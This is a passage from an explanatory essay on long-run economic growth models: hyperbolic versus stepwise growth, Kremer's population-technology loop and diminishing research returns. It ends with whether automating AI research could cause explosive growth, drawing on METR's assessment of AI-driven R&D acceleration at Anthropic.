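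Garfinkel mainly disputed the claim that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to output (B = 1). Roodman replied that the test should instead be whether B is positive, because any B above zero implies that output eventually becomes infinite. His own estimate of 0.55 is many standard errors from zero.

That reply does not rule out a single step. Under either account, growth was slow while the economy was small and fast once it was large. Fitting a curve to the whole record will therefore give a positive B even if the growth rate changed only once. Separating the two accounts would require evidence that growth rose with size within a period. The figures before 1700 are too poor to show this. Good figures exist since 1960, and over that time world output has grown more than ninefold with no rise in its growth rate.

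Christiano defended the smooth curve because it is simpler. A model with more adjustable parameters can match more histories, so a close match is weaker evidence for it. Hanson's three-mode model has eight parameters (a starting level and a growth rate for each mode, and a p for each of two transitions), while a plain hyperbola has three. Hanson's model does fit the record more closely. The best hyperbola in his paper has an average error of 10% and becomes infinite in 2004. But the extra parameters would give his model some of that advantage whatever the true process was.

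Christiano also pointed out that steady growth with random variation can produce apparent steps in the total. If one small group grows much faster than everyone else, world figures barely move until the group is large, and then they jump. He gave the example of an automated sector that doubles every year or two. It would add about 5 percentage points to total growth once it made up a tenth of the economy, and 10 points a year or two later. He accepted that the arrival of farming might have been a real break, when people began to grow more food than they found. He also accepted Garfinkel's basic point that the data cannot show whether growth was speeding up before the Industrial Revolution.

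Roodman conceded more after his model failed to account for nineteenth-century growth. He wrote that growth may well accelerate in episodes, and that the episodes may all be in the past. But he did not think an episodic history implied a calmer future. Hanson's growth modes are also episodes, and he forecast that output would double about every two weeks in the next one. Nobody in the exchange had a simple theory of why episodes begin, and without one the step account cannot be used to predict whether another is due.

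### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

The additive curve bends the other way from the hyperbola. Economists normally assume that TFP grows exponentially, so that each year's gain is proportional to the level already reached. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compared this with a model in which the gain is a constant amount. The two models, with A for TFP, are:

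exponential: log A(t+τ) = log A(t) + gτ + noise

additive: A(t+τ) = A(t) + bτ + noise

If American TFP in 1947 is set at 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That gain amounted to growth of 2.5% at the start, 1.25% after 40 years, when TFP had doubled, and 1% after 60 years. On the additive model, the slowdown in American productivity growth that has long puzzled economists needs no explanation, because the yearly gain did not shrink.

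Jones and his colleagues let both g and b drift over time, so that the exponential model could adapt. They scored each model on its forecasts ten years ahead. Up to 1960 the results were inconclusive. By 2022 the additive model's probability was close to 1, even for someone who started out strongly favouring the exponential model. In a panel of 23 countries, the additive model did better for most, and the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% larger. Forecasts by American professional economists also matched the additive model better, apart from some optimistic official forecasts between 2017 and 2021.

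Extending the yearly gain of 0.025 forward gives TFP growth of about 0.9% in 2019 and 0.5% in 2100. With capital's share at 0.35, the long-run formula converts these rates into growth in output per worker of about 1.4% and 0.8%. Both are below the steady 2% growth in American output per person. Increases in capital, schooling or working hours can make up the difference for a time, but schooling and hours cannot rise forever.

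The finding applies to the period since about 1930. Around then the yearly gain in American TFP began to rise. On a scale where TFP in 1890 is 1, it went from about 0.02 to about 0.07 by 1950. Neither model could have forecast this rise. Jones and colleagues also say they can reject strongly exponential growth but not a milder upward curve. Their result is good evidence about what productivity does between accelerations, and it counts against expecting the present trend to speed up by itself. It does not show whether a new technology could raise the yearly gain again, as electrification and other technologies may have done in the 1930s.

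### Rescaling the British acceleration

A common reply to people who find explosive growth absurd is that someone in 1700 would have found modern growth just as absurd. The economist Matt Clancy objects to this comparison in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (2026). He starts from British output per person, which grew by 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, about 15 times faster. But at the outset of the Industrial Revolution, single years with ten times the average growth were fairly common, because harvests and other shocks moved output by far more than 0.07%. Years with ten times today's average growth are much rarer.

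Clancy therefore measures the acceleration in standard deviations of year-to-year growth instead of as a ratio. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a year's growth from the average. Applying the same number of standard deviations to the present amounts to this:

new rate = present rate + (1.02 − 0.07) × (standard deviation now / standard deviation then)

He forecasts that output per person in the most advanced economies will grow about 2.8% a year, which would double it in 25 years instead of 35. If that rate lasted, it would be a new growth regime, though much slower than explosive growth.

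The volatility adjustment has little effect on the forecast. Adding the raw acceleration of 0.95 percentage points to a present growth rate of 2% gives 2.95%, close to the adjusted figure of 2.8%. A 15-fold acceleration would imply 30% growth, and nearly all of the gap between 2.8% and 30% comes from adding the historical change instead of multiplying by it.

Forecasts that multiply growth by the size of a past acceleration are hard to trust because the starting rate was so close to zero. Crafts and Mills put medieval growth at between 0.00% and 0.06% a year and late Victorian growth at 1.03%, so the multiple could be anywhere from 17 to infinity. With Broadberry's averages of 0.13% for 1086 to 1700 and 0.48% for 1700 to 1870, it is less than four. The rise in the same sources is between 0.35 and about 1 percentage point. Adding that to 2% gives roughly 2.4% to 3%, a much narrower range than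 the multiples produce.

Clancy's case can rest on sustained growth rather than single good years, which are a poor guide to what an economy can sustain. English output per person had already grown by about 0.8% a year in two long spells, after the Black Death and after 1663, so someone in 1800 could have known of growth close to the rate that was coming. No leading economy has had a comparable spell at 20% or 30%, so the reply about the incredulous observer of 1700 is weaker than it sounds.

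A narrow range can still be wrong. Adding is appropriate if a new technology contributes a certain amount of growth on top of existing growth. If AI multiplied the number of effective researchers by ten, and new techniques arrived ten times as fast, multiplying would be more accurate. The size of past harvest shocks doesn't show which method is right. The medieval figures also contain measurement errors, which probably make growth look more variable than it was and so lower Clancy's estimate.

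### How much two or three events can support

Hanson's forecast rests on three past jumps, including the one from animal brains. If another jump occurs and comes from the same probability distribution as those three, it has exactly a one-in-two chance of falling between the smallest and the largest of them, whatever the shape of the distribution. So even on Hanson's assumptions, the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks has only an even chance of containing the next doubling time. If brains are not a fair comparison with economies, two jumps remain and the chance is one in three.

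The jump from hunting to farming is also doubtful. Hanson's hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, but the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado whom Zahid and his colleagues studied doubled in number about every 1,700 years. Hanson's farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as his hunting economy, but only about twice as fast as these foragers. Both doubling times could be right, since the first is an average over two million years and the second covers 7,000 years during which the climate was improving. But then the size of the jump depends on which period of foraging one chooses. That leaves the Industrial Revolution as the only acceleration with good records both before and after it, and a range can't be estimated from one case.

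One case shows that a growth rate can hold for centuries and then change for good, so a forecaster who gives another lasting acceleration no chance is overconfident. The size of that chance depends on whether the forecaster counts years or doublings of output. The leading economy has had perhaps two lasting accelerations since 1270, one in Britain and one when the United States took over the lead. If such events come at random, that rate makes another one about 6% likely in any 25 years. Hanson counted doublings instead. The industrial economy has already gone through more of them than the hunting or farming economies did, so by that measure the next acceleration is overdue.

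Halperin poses a similar choice when he asks whether to base forecasts on the last 150 years of steady growth at the frontier or on the much longer record of shortening doubling times. The record cannot settle the question, because measuring time in years and measuring it in doublings of the economy give similar results only when growth is steady, and there has been too little steady growth at different rates to compare the two. Measuring in doublings makes sense only if a larger economy finds new techniques faster than a smaller one.

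## How population and technology sped each other up

A larger population may find new techniques faster because it contains more people who might think of one. If better techniques then support more people, as in Malthus's theory, population and technology speed each other up. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modeled this loop and tested the model on his table of world population.

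### From more people to faster growth

Unlike other inputs, an idea takes the same effort to find however many people use it, and the loop depends on this difference. A second field needs a second plough, but nobody has to invent the plough again. A larger population therefore gets more ideas without each person getting a smaller share of them.

With capital left out and the amount of land fixed, output is

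Y = A L^(1−a)

L is now the whole population, and a is land's share of income instead of capital's. Income per person is A L^(−a), which falls as people crowd onto the land. On Malthus's assumption, population grows until income is back at a subsistence level c. Setting A L^(−a) equal to c gives the population that a given technology can support:

L = (A/c)^(1/a)

growth of L = (growth of A) / a

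If a is 1/3, a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3% more people. Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people, with d standing for the research productivity of each:

growth of A = d L

growth of L = (d/a) L

So the growth rate of population is proportional to population. This is the hyperbolic curve with B = 1 that von Foerster fitted in 1960, now with an economic explanation.

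The population L in the model has to include everyone whose ideas can eventually spread to one another, which over thousands of years means most of the world. The model therefore does not imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer points out that Belgium has fewer people than Zaire but can use techniques from everywhere.

### When each idea is harder to find than the last

The simple version assumes that a thousand people raise technology by the same percentage whether they start from stone tools or steam engines. A more general formula, which Kremer took from the economist Charles Jones, drops that assumption:

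growth of A = d L^m A^(−b)

The exponent m measures how much extra people help. It is below 1 if they often duplicate each other's discoveries, and above 1 if a larger population allows more specialisation. The exponent b measures how much harder the next percentage gain becomes as technology advances. At subsistence A equals c L^a, and substituting this for A gives

growth of L = constant × L^(m − ab)

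Growth speeds up as population rises only if m/a is greater than b. When technology improves by 1%, it supports 1/a percent more people, who raise the rate of discovery by m/a percent. But the improvement also makes further discoveries b percent harder. If the first effect is larger, the next 1% improvement takes less time.

The table shows one case with b below its threshold and one with b above it. Both have m = 1 and a = 1/3, so the threshold is 3, and in both the population first doubles after 1,000 years.

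| b | Exponent m − ab | First three doublings (years) | Growth rate after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1,000, 630, 397 | about 100 times as high |
| 4 | −1/3 | 1,000, 1,260, 1,587 | about a tenth as high |

When b is 1, a constant population would raise technology by a constant amount each year, as in the additive model of productivity, but the loop still accelerates because population grows. When b is 4, technology and population keep growing forever, but more and more slowly. Growth can therefore accelerate even as ideas become harder to find, as long as the difficulty doesn't rise too quickly.

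### Tests on world population and on regions cut off by the sea

Kremer first compared the growth rate of world population with its level over 37 periods since one million BC. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the simple model requires. Three other population series gave slopes between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points per billion people.

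He argued that random errors in the figures would work against his argument, since underestimating the population in one period makes growth in the next look too fast. That is true of random errors, but guesses about ancient populations can all be wrong in the same direction. Most of the variation also comes from recent centuries, when everyone agrees that growth accelerated.

The growth rate could also have risen because technology sped itself up, with each invention making the next one easier and population merely following. To produce the same population curve without any effect of population on ideas, b would have to be about −3. Technology should then have grown eight times as fast after it doubled following the Second World War, but nothing close to that happened. Kremer could not rule out that the formula had changed over time, but he thought it less plausible that inventions had stopped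 making further inventions easier just as science became systematic.

Kremer's second test compares isolated regions, so it does not depend on the pattern of growth in world history. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the largest had the most people and should have advanced fastest. Kremer chose the value of d/a that matched the Old World's population density in 1500, then used it to predict the densities of the other regions.

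| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The four regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and the Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which was smaller still, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. If size had no effect on technology, the four larger regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order.

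The predicted densities add little to that ranking. The value of d/a that fits the Old World is about six times the value from the world population figures. It puts the Old World so close to the point where the curve becomes infinite that lowering d/a by 1% would cut the predicted population by about 60%. With the same value, the model predicts a density for the Americas that is one-sixth of the actual one. The model correctly predicts hardly any growth in Australia and Tasmania over 11,500 years, but other causes could also explain the lack of growth. The regions differed in land and climate too, and more than half of Australia is desert. Still, the ranking is better evidence than the time series because it does not rely on guesses about the world's population in 5000 BC.

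Innovation may also have mattered less than the model assumes. Garfinkel reaches that view in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* after what he describes as some shallow reading on the history of agriculture. Population can grow for a long time without new ideas if people settle empty land or carry existing crops to new places. For example, the potato, an imported crop, supported a large rise in Ireland's population in the century before the Great Famine. This kind of growth still depends on ideas, since someone had to domesticate the potato first, but its timing depends more on ships and migration than on how many people are alive to invent things. Kremer himself suggested that settlement might explain some of the growth before 200 BC.

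### How the loop broke

Ideas can spread as fast as people can copy them, but population growth is limited by how fast people can have and raise children. In Kremer's full model, population therefore takes time to catch up with technology. If population can grow by at most 2% a year and a is 1/3, income per person starts to rise once the loop pushes technology growth above about 0.7% a year, because population can no longer keep up.

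At first, extra income led to population growth. In *Population, Technology, and Growth*, Galor and Weil (1997) report that total output in Western Europe grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6% a year between 1700 and 1820, and that population grew two-thirds as fast as output in both periods. Fertility in England and Wales rose until 1871, then fell quickly, from 154 births a year per 1,000 women of childbearing age in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Between 1929 and 1990, Western Europe's population grew only a fifth as fast as its output.

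This fall in births, after an earlier fall in deaths, is the demographic transition. Galor (2012) writes in *Fertility and Growth* that it has swept the world since the end of the nineteenth century. Economists have proposed several reasons why richer parents have fewer children. Higher wages, especially for women, increase the income parents give up to spend time with a child. Schooling also becomes more worthwhile, and parents come to depend less on their children for support.

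According to Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, more output stopped leading to more people in about 1880. That date fits the richest countries, but world population growth kept rising until the late 1960s, partly because poor countries imported medicine and public health measures without first becoming rich. In both rich and poor countries, population had stopped following local output in the way Malthus described.

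### Stagnation, take-off and fewer births in one model

Kremer assumed that births fall once incomes are high enough. In unified growth theory, economists try to derive this fall from parents' choices, so that a single set of equations produces the long stagnation, the take-off and the slowdown in population growth.

In Galor and Weil's model, parents divide their time for children between having more and educating each one. While techniques change slowly, children can learn what they need by watching their parents, and schooling is not worth the time it takes. When techniques change faster, parents' knowledge goes out of date and education becomes more valuable. The rate of technological progress depends on the population's size and education.

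A small population therefore starts out with slow progress, no schooling and subsistence incomes. It can stay in this state for thousands of years, but it grows slightly, and each increase in population speeds up progress a little. Eventually progress is fast enough for parents to begin educating their children. Educated children speed up progress further, which makes education more valuable still, and the stagnant state disappears. At first the extra income also pays for more children, so population growth rises. Once families are safely above subsistence, that effect stops, and parents shift from having more children to educating them better.

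The sequence fits English history reasonably well. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 5.2 years for those born in the 1850s and 9.1 for those born around 1900, while fertility peaked in between. Galor and Weil also cite some evidence that technological change increases schooling. In a study of India's Green Revolution, new crops raised the return to education and school enrolment followed. But they did not fit their model to data, and it does not predict when growth takes off or make a firm prediction about population growth afterwards. Population size also cannot explain why growth took off in Britain before China, which had far more people. Galor and Weil leave such differences to be explained by culture and policy.

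Charles Jones (1999) quantified a similar story in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* In his model, births first rise with wages, because food takes up less of a family's income, and later fall, because an hour spent on children means giving up more consumption. He set m at 3/4, b at 1/2 and land's share at 1/3. Income per person takes off only if m/b > a, the same condition that makes the Malthusian loop accelerate. Otherwise, technology and population still grow forever, but income per person never takes off.

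Simulated from 25,000 BC, the model produces thousands of years of very slow growth and then a sharp rise around the time of the Industrial Revolution, without any external shock. However, the simulated population is higher than the historical figures throughout. To match those figures exactly, Jones let the share of output that goes to inventors change over time, as a measure of property rights and other institutions that reward new ideas. The yearly number of new ideas then rises 110,000-fold by the twentieth century. A factor of 108 comes from the larger population, a factor of 4 from the help of earlier ideas, and a factor of 245 from better rewards. Without the twentieth-century improvement in rewards, the simulated Industrial Revolution comes more than 300 years later.

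The factor of 245 is weak evidence about property rights because Jones had no historical data on what inventors earned. He assumed a share of 5% for the twentieth century and calculated the earlier shares to make the model match the population table. The calculated shares therefore reflect any errors in that table and any causes of growth he left out. The share for 500 BC to AD 600 is zero, which implies that nobody in the world had a new idea during a period that included Greek science and the Roman Empire. The simulation also has population growth peaking in 2025, more than half a century late, and population levelling off at about 25 billion. It shows that one model can generate both stagnation and take-off, but its division of the credit between population and institutions is much less reliable.

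### Steady growth from ever more researchers

Once births no longer respond to output, the number of people looking for ideas grows at a rate that the loop does not set. Let R be the number of researchers and n its growth rate:

growth of A = d R^m A^(−b)

For technology to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant. R^m grows at m × n, and A^b grows at b times the growth rate of A, so the two must be equal:

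growth of A = m n / b

If technology grows faster than m n / b for a while, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than research effort, and growth slows back to that rate. If technology grows more slowly, research effort outpaces the difficulty, and growth picks up. The long-run rate does not depend on d, the productivity of each researcher. Doubling d, or doubling the number of researchers once, raises growth for a time and leaves technology permanently better, but the growth rate returns to m n / b. Growth at the frontier then stays constant because research effort grows steadily while ideas get steadily harder to find.

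*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that each researcher in the United States contributes less to growth in total factor productivity (TFP) than in the past. The paper measures research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Since the 1930s this number has risen 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth has if anything declined. Percentage TFP growth per researcher has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year.

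The national figures could mislead if the economy keeps adding new products and the number of researchers per product doesn't grow, so Bloom and colleagues looked at individual technologies. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5% a year. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms they examined, though they trusted the company data less.

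Part of the fall in research productivity comes from measuring it as percentage growth per researcher, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. If every researcher added the same absolute amount to technology, percentage growth per researcher would still halve each time technology doubled. But American TFP has less than tripled since 1947, so the choice of measure explains only a small part of the 41-fold fall.

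The formula has more trouble explaining why growth was steady for so long. Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at a roughly constant rate. Research effort grew much faster than population because a rising share of people and money went into research. That can reconcile the formula with steady growth, but only if the rising share happened to offset the slowdown in population growth for more than a century. Roodman concludes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

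The modern figures also raise doubt about whether the ancient loop sped up. If m is 1, research productivity falls b times as fast as technology grows. American TFP grew by about 1.5% a year between 1947 and 2014, so a 5.1% annual fall in research productivity implies that b is about 3.4. With land's share at 1/3, the Malthusian loop speeds up only if b is below 3, so it would have slowed down. Kremer had put m at 1.2 and b at 0.6, far on the accelerating side. He assumed TFP growth of 2% and, for n, used population growth of 1% instead of growth in research effort. Garfinkel found the same kind of sensitivity when he used more recent data for a key parameter and the model no longer clearly predicted hyperbolic growth.

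Neither choice of n is obviously right. Research spending probably overstates growth in the number of people finding ideas, because it leaves out most of the mechanics and farmers who used to improve things as they worked. The result depends just as much on land's share. Kremer thought one-third was high, and he tried one-tenth when he included capital. That raises the threshold for b from 3 to 10, so growth in the model accelerates even with b at 3.4. The loop is a plausible explanation of why growth sped up over the very long run, but modern estimates cannot confirm that it was strong enough.

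Future growth depends more on how fast research effort grows than on how large it is. If growth in research effort slowed from 4.3% a year to 1%, with m at 1 and b at 3.4, TFP growth would eventually settle at about 0.3% a year. The share of people who do research cannot rise forever, and population growth is slowing, so Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible this century. He also considers explosive growth plausible, because if AI systems could do research, extra output could be used to buy more researchers.

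## What changes if research can be automated

If AI systems can do research, the supply of researchers depends on the number of computers and how much research the software gets out of each one, rather than on births. Companies can buy computers with the proceeds of earlier research, and research can improve the software, so better technology could again lead to more researchers, as it did when it allowed populations to grow.

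In the simplest version, AI does all the research and total research effort is

R = S C

C is the computing power available to run AI researchers. S is software efficiency, the amount of research work that AI does per unit of computing power. Doubling either one doubles research effort. Better software can increase S by allowing more AI researchers or more capable ones to run on the same computing power.

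### Software progress on fixed hardware

Suppose first that nobody adds any computers and that the AI researchers work only on AI software. The idea production function from the last section then becomes

growth of S = d R^m S^(−b)

where m measures how much extra researchers help and b how much harder each further percentage gain becomes. Putting S C in place of R, with C constant, gives

growth of S = constant × S^(m − b)

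Software progress speeds up if m is greater than b. The usual way to write this condition uses the returns to research effort, r:

r = m / b > 1

When research effort grows steadily, software efficiency doubles r times for every doubling of effort. If r is 2, one doubling of effort doubles efficiency twice. When AI does the research, this quadruples the effort, so each round of improvement is larger than the last. If r is 0.5, each round is half as large as the one before. The table assumes that m is 1 and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year.

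| r | First four doublings (months) | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | never |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | never |
| 1.5 | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6.0 | 4.9 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 | 3.4 years |

Every task takes some computation, so real software can't become infinitely efficient. The last column therefore only shows how quickly the loop would reach limits that the formula leaves out.

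The condition is stricter than the one for the Malthusian loop, where b only had to be less than three times m if land's share was one-third. A 1% improvement in software makes it possible to run only 1% more AI researchers, so b has to be less than m. But the new loop is much faster, because copying a program takes minutes and raising a researcher takes more than twenty years.

The value of r is hard to establish and differs widely between fields. For the American economy as a whole, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply a b of about 3.4 and therefore an r of about 0.3, which is far too low. Their figures for computer chips imply an r of about 5, which is high enough. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings.

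For AI software, r was above 1 if efficiency grew faster than research effort. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that the computing power needed for a given result falls to about a sixth. Laboratories are very unlikely to have expanded their research staff that fast, so r is probably above 1 if only people count as effort. But experiments also use computing power, and counting its growth as effort lowers the estimate of r.

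All this assumes that AI does all the research. If it does only a share s, and the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is 1, then R is proportional to (S C)^s and the condition becomes s × r > 1. With r at 1.5, AI would have to do more than two-thirds of the research for software progress to keep accelerating by itself. Below that share, automation would speed up progress without causing continued acceleration.

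### Hardware paid for by growing output

AI work also produces goods and services, and some of the proceeds can pay for more computers. Suppose that 1% more AI work raises output by e percent, and that the stock of computers keeps pace with output, as it would in the long run if the economy spent a constant share of its output on them at a constant price:

C = constant × (S C)^e

Solving for C and multiplying by S gives the total research effort:

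S C = constant × S^(1/(1−e))

A 1% gain in software now raises research effort by 1/(1−e) percent, because the extra output pays for extra hardware. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth of S = constant × S^(m/(1−e) − b)

The exponent is positive if r + e > 1. If AI work has no effect on output, e is zero and the condition is again r > 1. If e is 0.3, r need only exceed 0.7. As e approaches 1, AI work becomes the artificial labour of Edhan and Hellman, and hardware and output can drive each other up with very little improvement in software.

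An AI company can start a similar loop before national output responds, because it pays for computers out of its own revenue and its investors' money. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026. Revenue can grow this fast because these companies are still small relative to the economy. Spending on data centres is already about 2.5% of American GDP, so it could rise at most fortyfold before it used up the country's entire output. After that, it could grow only as fast as output.

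### Many fields of research at once

The number of AI researchers depends on hardware as well as software. Better chips run more of them, and those researchers can help design better chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model of such links. The model extends the kind of equation that Jones uses to an economy with a network of research sectors, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive.

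Automation sets off technological feedback from sector to sector in this network, and economic feedback as higher output finances further research. Davidson and colleagues derive that growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. By "explosive" they mean superexponential growth, not the threshold of 30% a year in Davidson's 2021 report.

The loops can therefore accelerate growth together even if none is strong enough alone. In a simple case, better software, better chips and more spending on hardware all multiply the amount of AI labour, and people do the remaining research with an elasticity of 1. The strengths of the loops then add up, and growth accelerates if their sum is above 1. The example below uses the returns implied by Bloom and colleagues for chips and for technology in general. The values for software and for e are assumptions,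 chosen so that neither loop would be enough by itself.

| Loop | Returns to research (r) | Share of research done by AI | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.7 | 100% | 0.70 |
| Chips | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| All other technology | 0.3 | 5% | 0.015 |
| Output paying for hardware (e) | – | – | 0.10 |
| Total | | | about 1.07 |

The sum falls to about 0.37 without the software loop, about 0.82 without the chip loop, and about 0.97, just too low, without the spending loop. Software matters most here because AI does all of the software research, but a small amount of automation in chip design contributes a lot because chip research has had high returns. Those returns may not last, since transistors are approaching the size of a few atoms. The loops also run at different speeds, because new software can be in use within days, whereas a new chip has to be manufactured first.

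Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in the other sectors, their model reaches a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. They find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it gives no evidence on when or whether that will happen. The six-year figure also depends on recent trends in AI, which are much faster than those in most technologies. The paper establishes more firmly that a forecaster cannot rule out explosive growth by showing that r is below 1 for software alone.

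### Rapid growth in research effort without a loop

Research could also speed up greatly for some years even if none of these conditions hold. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year and that AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster. If human effort grows by 4%, AI labour multiplies about 20-fold every year. They think this could compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

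As in Christiano's example of an automated sector, the total changes little at first and then rises very suddenly. Suppose AI contributes 1% as much research as people do. After a year of growth at these rates, the combined research effort is 23% larger. It roughly quadruples in the second year and rises 16-fold in the third, because AI now contributes nearly all of the research.

In the last section's long-run formula, technology grows m/b times as fast as research effort. Even with b at 3.4, which is too high for a software loop, technology would improve very quickly for as long as AI research effort kept growing 20-fold a year. That growth may be hard to sustain, because five more years of it would multiply AI labour about three million times, and part of it comes from ever larger purchases of hardware. Also, 20 times as much AI labour amounts to 20 times as much research effort only if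 AI can do every part of the work.

### Whether the loop has begun

The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". AI researchers now use AI in their own work. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see this as the early stages of the process Good described, while others see it as a more mundane use of tools in work that people direct.

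The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

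Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

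METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably influenced its beginning in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. But AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. On this evidence, AI was greatly speeding up the work of human researchers but had not replaced them.

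Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help to estimate r. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a letter to a House of Commons committee, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. According to the letter, the redactions removed commercially sensitive information that could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and declined to give the committee the full version.

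Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold.

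By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced in an amended securities filing that it had. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's measurements.

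A doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, reasons that model capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. In a Cobb–Douglas formula that weights the two equally, labour has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, she settles on a labour increase of about tenfold by now. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

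That would be a large change in a short time. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed that AI was then speeding up Anthropic's labour by a factor of only about 1.55. It estimated that a fourfold speed-up would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. People are poor judges of how much work they would have done without a tool, so the twelvefold figure by itself deserves little weight. Its agreement with Cotra's calculation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because her assumptions allow for figures well above or below ten.

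Even a tenfold speed-up could be a one-off gain, after which software progress would slow back towards its old rate. Public data cover only about one year of faster progress, which is too short to distinguish such a gain from an accelerating feedback loop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

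### Experiments take computing power and time

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests run on the same scarce computers as the researchers do. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If hardware is fixed, better software increases the supply of research labour but not the computing power available for experiments. A 1% gain in software efficiency then raises research effort by only 0.55%, so progress would accelerate only if r exceeded about 1.8. If computing power and labour were harder to substitute for each other than in this formula, adding labour alone would soon be of little use.

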